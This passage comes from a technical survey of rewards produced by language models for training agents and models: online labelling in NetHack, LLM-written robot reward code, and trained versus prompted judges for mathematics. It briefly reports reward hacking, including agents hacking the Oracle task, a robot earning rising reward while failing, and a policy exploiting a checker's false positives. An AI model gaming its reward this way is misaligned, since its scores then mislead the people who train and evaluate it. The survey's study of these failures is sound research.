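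Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024), in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, removed this requirement. Their system, ONI, sends messages from the agent's current games to a language model on a separate machine. The agent keeps playing while the model labels the messages, and each label affects the agent's rewards once it arrives. Training ran at 80% to 95% of its normal speed.

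During a run of 2 billion steps, which took 19 to 20 hours, a small Llama model labelled about 810,000 messages, or 0.04% of the number of steps. At that rate, labelling every step would take about five and a half years. Storing answers would help because many steps produce the same message, but Zheng and colleagues reasonably conclude that the 2023 method of querying the model throughout training doesn't scale to tasks like this.

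They tested three ways of using the answers:

- Retrieval stores a label of "helpful" or "unhelpful" for each message. A message with no label yet earns 0.
- Classification trains a network on the same labels, so it can also reward new messages.
- Ranking trains a reward model on comparisons between messages, as *Motif* does.

Depending on the task, agents had to raise their game score, reach a staircase on the third or fourth level, or find a character called the Oracle. They received the task's own reward plus a weighted reward from the language model. Without the language model's reward, agents did reasonably well on the game score but failed completely at the other tasks, which gave no reward until completed. Over five runs per task, the classification version matched *Motif* on everything except the Oracle task. That task is a weak measure of skill because earlier research found that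 agents can hack its reward.

Ranking was no better than classification, and retrieval was nearly as good as both. Retrieval's success in NetHack complicates the earlier result, because retrieval is a direct reward with stored answers. It probably helped that an unhelpful message earns exactly 0, so dull moments don't add up, and that the reward includes a term that depends on what has already happened in the episode. Zheng and colleagues also tested a method that compared messages with written goals through simple word embeddings, which did well when its reward included that term and failed completely without it. How a system handles dull and repeated moments may therefore matter at least as much as whether its language model scores or compares.

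A learned reward model had a clearer advantage when labels were scarce. With only 1% of the labels, retrieval did much worse, while classification did about as well as before. Labelling with four graphics processors instead of one produced many more labels but no significant improvement. When Zheng and colleagues reran *Motif* on two tasks, they also found no significant difference between Llama models of 8 billion and 70 billion weights.

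They also gave agents two opposite instructions, to collect gold without killing monsters and to kill monsters without collecting gold. With word embeddings, both instructions produced nearly the same behaviour, presumably because they contain nearly the same words. Labels from the language model produced different behaviour for each instruction. Users' objectives often include something to avoid, so this is a strong reason to prefer a language model to a similarity measure that takes little compute.

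### Generated reward code for robots

Reward code avoids the labelling problem because a program can run at every step. In Klissarov and colleagues' MetaWorld experiments, its results depended heavily on what they gave the language model that wrote the code.

| Source of the reward | Extra help | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Code by GPT-4o, reading camera images | None | 0% |
| Code by GPT-4o, reading camera images | An expert demonstration | 79% |
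| Code by GPT-4o, reading the robot's measurements | None | 5% |
| Code by GPT-4o, reading the robot's measurements | Background knowledge of the task | 76% |
| Code by Llama 3 70B, reading the robot's measurements | Background knowledge of the task | 10% |
| Preferences from PaliGemma, reading camera images | None | 72% |

The margins of error are 6 to 8 points for the three high scores, so they are effectively tied.

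Work from 2026 has made the code more reliable by giving it more structure. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, have GPT-4o break a robot's task into stages, such as moving to an object and grasping it. In a single answer, it writes the list of stages, a function that identifies the current stage, and a function Φ that measures overall progress. The reward is

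r = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + a bonus if the task is complete

This is potential-based shaping, so mistakes in the potential function Φ can slow learning but can't change which policy is best. The agent also receives a description of its current stage, converted to numbers.

Zhang and colleagues ran five seeds per task in MetaWorld and ManiSkill, another robot simulator. On two hard tasks, picking an object out of a hole and lifting a peg upright, their method succeeded nearly 100% of the time, while the comparison methods stayed below 15%. Using Φ itself as the reward worked much worse. The success rate rose at first, then fell even though the reward kept rising, because some failed attempts earned a high reward.

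Mo (2026), in *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning*, treats the reward as a sum of separate terms, such as speed, stability and smoothness. The language model writes several versions of each term, and a program measures how similar they are in wording and in meaning. The term's uncertainty is

U = 1 − max(similarity in wording, similarity in meaning)

If the two similarities are 0.6 and 0.9, U is 0.1. The language model rewrites terms with high uncertainty, and a search procedure then tunes each term separately. If the model misunderstands the task in the same way every time, the versions will agree and U will be low, even though they are wrong.

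Mo compared the method with Eureka, which improves reward code over several rounds of training, and Text2Reward, which can revise its code after human feedback. The comparison used 20 tasks for a pair of robot hands and nine other simulated robots in the IsaacGym collection.

| Source of the reward | Success rate, two-handed tasks | Score on IsaacGym |
|---|---|---|
| Task's own measure of success | 10.4% | 0.00 |
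| Code written by people | 45.9% | 1.00 |
| Eureka | 55.3% | 2.66 |
| Text2Reward | 56.9% | 2.78 |
| Mo's method | 65.6% | 5.62 |

The IsaacGym score assigns 0 to the result of training on the task's own measure and 1 to the result of training on human-written reward code. Scores can be misleadingly large when the human-written code does only slightly better than the task's measure. If the task's measure, the human-written code and the generated code led to results of 10, 12 and 30 respectively, the generated code would score (30 − 10) / (12 − 10) = 10. That one task would add about 1.1 to a plain average over nine tasks. The success rates are easier to interpret, but they use the best of ten saved policies from each run, which favors methods with unstable training.

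The two 2026 studies show progress in writing reward code, but they don't show that code is the best source of a reward, because neither included a learned reward model or a prompted judge. The simulators also gave the programs exact measurements and a definite test of success, neither of which a user who wants a considerate negotiator can supply.

### Training language models with trained judges

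Calling a judge is more practical when the agent is itself a language model. Writing an answer takes seconds, so one more call to read it doesn't take up most of the running time. In an early comparison published in 2024, Lee and colleagues trained models to summarize text and found that direct scores from a language model worked better than a reward model distilled from the same kind of AI feedback. This is the opposite of the NetHack result, but the setting is very different. A summary gets one score, so errors don't accumulate over thousands of steps, and a direct judge can't go out of date in the way a reward model trained on earlier summaries can.

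Models that reason before answering have since changed the comparison. In March 2026, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, compared such judges with scalar reward models, which learn from human preferences and output a number without any written reasoning. They call their method RLLM, for reinforcement learning with a language model as the reward model. Its best version trains the judge first:

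1. The model to be improved, Qwen3-1.7B, writes 16 answers to each of a set of mathematics problems.
2. A much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, labels each answer correct or incorrect. This produces a balanced set of 18,774 examples.
3. Qwen3-32B learns to judge these answers. It writes out its reasoning and gives a verdict, and it earns a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the label.
4. Qwen3-1.7B trains on 3,000 other problems, with the judge's score as its reward and no reference answers.

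Under the definitions used here, this judge is a learned reward model that also writes its reasoning. Aggarwal and colleagues also tested several judges that were given only a prompt. The table shows the policy's average score on five mathematics competitions and its score on a set of physics problems. All of these problems have definite answers, so scoring them doesn't rely on the judge that supplied the reward.

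| Source of the reward | Type | Mathematics | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | | 35.20 | 15.57 |
| Athene, 8 billion weights | Scalar reward model | 29.75 | 13.18 |
| Skywork, 8 billion | Scalar reward model | 35.96 | 16.93 |
| AceMath, 7 billion | Scalar reward model | 36.12 | 16.24 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Prompted judge | 35.67 | 15.68 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | Prompted judge | 38.84 | 17.84 |
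| Qwen3, 32 billion | Prompted judge | 41.88 | 16.48 |
| GPT-OSS, 120 billion | Prompted judge | 41.29 | 16.36 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | Trained judge | 43.41 | 18.75 |

The trained judge beat the best scalar model by 7.3 points in mathematics, but it has more than four times as many weights. At a similar size, the prompted Llama judge did no better than the two best scalar models, so prompting a language model is not enough to give it an advantage. The small Qwen3 judge is more impressive because it had about a fifth of the weights and still beat every scalar model, while judging answers from a copy of itself. Skill at mathematical reasoning seems to matter more than size. In physics, though, the two largest prompted judges did slightly worse than Skywork.

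The added benefit of training the judge is less certain than the averages suggest. The trained judge leads the same model with a prompt by 1.53 points, but 1.32 of those come from a single competition, where the two policies scored 33.3% and 26.7%, a difference of two problems out of 30. On the other four competitions, the averages are 45.9 and 45.7. Without that single competition, prompted Qwen3-32B still leads the best scalar model by about 6 points.

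The scalar models were ready-made, while the judge was trained on answers from the same model it would judge. Training a scalar model on the same 18,774 labels would help explain the gap by separating the benefit of written reasoning from that of relevant training data.

Aggarwal and colleagues also compared judges with a rule-based program that checks an answer against a reference. When the program could easily check the answers to the training problems, it led to an average score of 39.63, close to the 40.87 from a trained judge with access to the same references. When the answers were complicated expressions, the program's average fell to 35.67, while the judge's was 43.24. As with computed payoffs in bargaining, a judge adds little where a simple program can measure the outcome.

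### Scoring one answer or comparing several

Aggarwal and colleagues returned to comparisons for open-ended requests. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 1,000 user requests, with a prompted copy of the same model as the judge. The model wrote eight answers to each request, and the judge read them one at a time, in pairs or in groups of three. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answers to a fixed set of alternatives.

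| How the judge read the answers | Win rate, hard requests | Win rate, creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.4% | 6.9% |
| One at a time | 5.3% | 12.4% |
| Each paired with one randomly chosen answer | 6.3% | 13.9% |
| Every pair | 8.5% | 14.7% |
| Every group of three | 10.1% | 13.1% |

On hard requests, comparing every pair of answers improved results, but scoring them one at a time did not. This agrees with the results from games, where a model could compare two situations more reliably than it could score one. Comparing pairs raises the number of readings per request from 8 to 56 if the judge reads all 28 pairs in both orders. Reading both orders guards against judges favouring an answer because of its position.

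Prompted judges did less well in creative writing. Athene, the scalar model that did badly in mathematics, raised the win rate to 15.8%, slightly above any of the prompted versions. On hard requests it lowered the rate to 4.3%. GPT-4.1 did the grading, so these figures share Sotopia's limitation of measuring what another language model prefers.

### When training on a judge makes the policy worse

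In another experiment, Aggarwal and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on problems whose answers are equations, matrices and other mathematical objects. They compared three ways of checking the model's answers against a reference. They measured the checkers' accuracy on 168 difficult cases where the rule-based program and a strong language model had disagreed.

| Checker | Agreement with people, difficult cases | Policy's average score |
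|---|---|---|
| No training | | 13.31 |
| Rule-based program | 6% | 16.30 |
| Small model fine-tuned as a checker | 83% | 9.54 |
| Prompted GPT-OSS-120B | 95% | 31.80 |

The fine-tuned checker agreed with people far more often than the program did, although the program's 6% agreement rate is unfair to it because the cases came from its disagreements with a stronger model. But the policy trained with the checker ended up worse than before training, and its score on one competition fell from 12.5% to 0.4%. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that even a slightly imperfect checker can do serious damage.

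False positives are a likely explanation for the decline. Among the difficult cases, about 17% of the answers that the fine-tuned checker accepted were wrong, compared with 3% for GPT-OSS-120B. A policy that learned to produce more of those wrong answers would decline in this way. Falling scores alone don't prove reward hacking, though, because the reward also has to rise. Zhang and colleagues observed both rising reward and falling performance when their robot trained on raw progress.

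However, the same fine-tuned checker raised Qwen3-1.7B's mathematics average from 35.20 to 37.67 when the model trained on a different set of hard problems. The damage therefore depends on the policy and the problems as well as on the checker, so a good result on one dataset doesn't guarantee a good result on another.

A high benchmark ranking does little to ensure that a reward model will work well in training. Skywork was the best publicly available reward model on a standard benchmark when Aggarwal and colleagues chose it, but training with it raised the average mathematics score by less than a point. A benchmark is a fixed test set, so it does not include the new answers that a policy produces during training.

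One defence is to train the judge on answers from the policy it will judge. Aggarwal and colleagues' 32-billion-weight judge, trained this way, produced a policy that averaged 43.41, compared with 41.88 when the judge was only prompted. They also trained two versions of the judge on answers from other models. Both became more accurate on answers like those they had trained on, but the policies trained with them averaged only 41.08 and 40.41. The competition that inflated the earlier comparison also accounts for more than half of these gaps, so the benefit is plausible but not well established. The policy also changes during training, so a judge trained once on its early answers could go out of date. The online labelling in NetHack addresses this by collecting new labels throughout training.

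The judge's ability relative to the policy matters too. Training Qwen3-1.7B to judge its own answers barely improved its accuracy, and the resulting policy averaged 37.79, slightly below the 38.84 reached with the untrained judge. The 32-billion-parameter model gained about 10 percentage points in accuracy from the same kind of training.

Giving the judge a reference answer makes it more accurate, but the benefit for the policy can be small. The trained judge was right 92% of the time with references, about 10 percentage points more than without them. The policies trained with the two versions of the judge scored almost the same, 43.24 with references and 43.41 without. The extra mistakes the judge made without references evidently did not harm the policy, whereas the fine-tuned checker's mistakes probably did harm the policy trained with it.

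Most training of language models also includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The policy maximizes

average reward − β × (distance from the original model)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. A policy that starts producing strange answers to please the judge has to earn enough extra reward to cover the distance. Aggarwal and colleagues set β at only 0.001 for the main judge experiments, which leaves the policy free to improve but provides little protection if the judge is wrong. A higher value would restrain both kinds of change, because the penalty can't distinguish a better answer from one that merely scores better.
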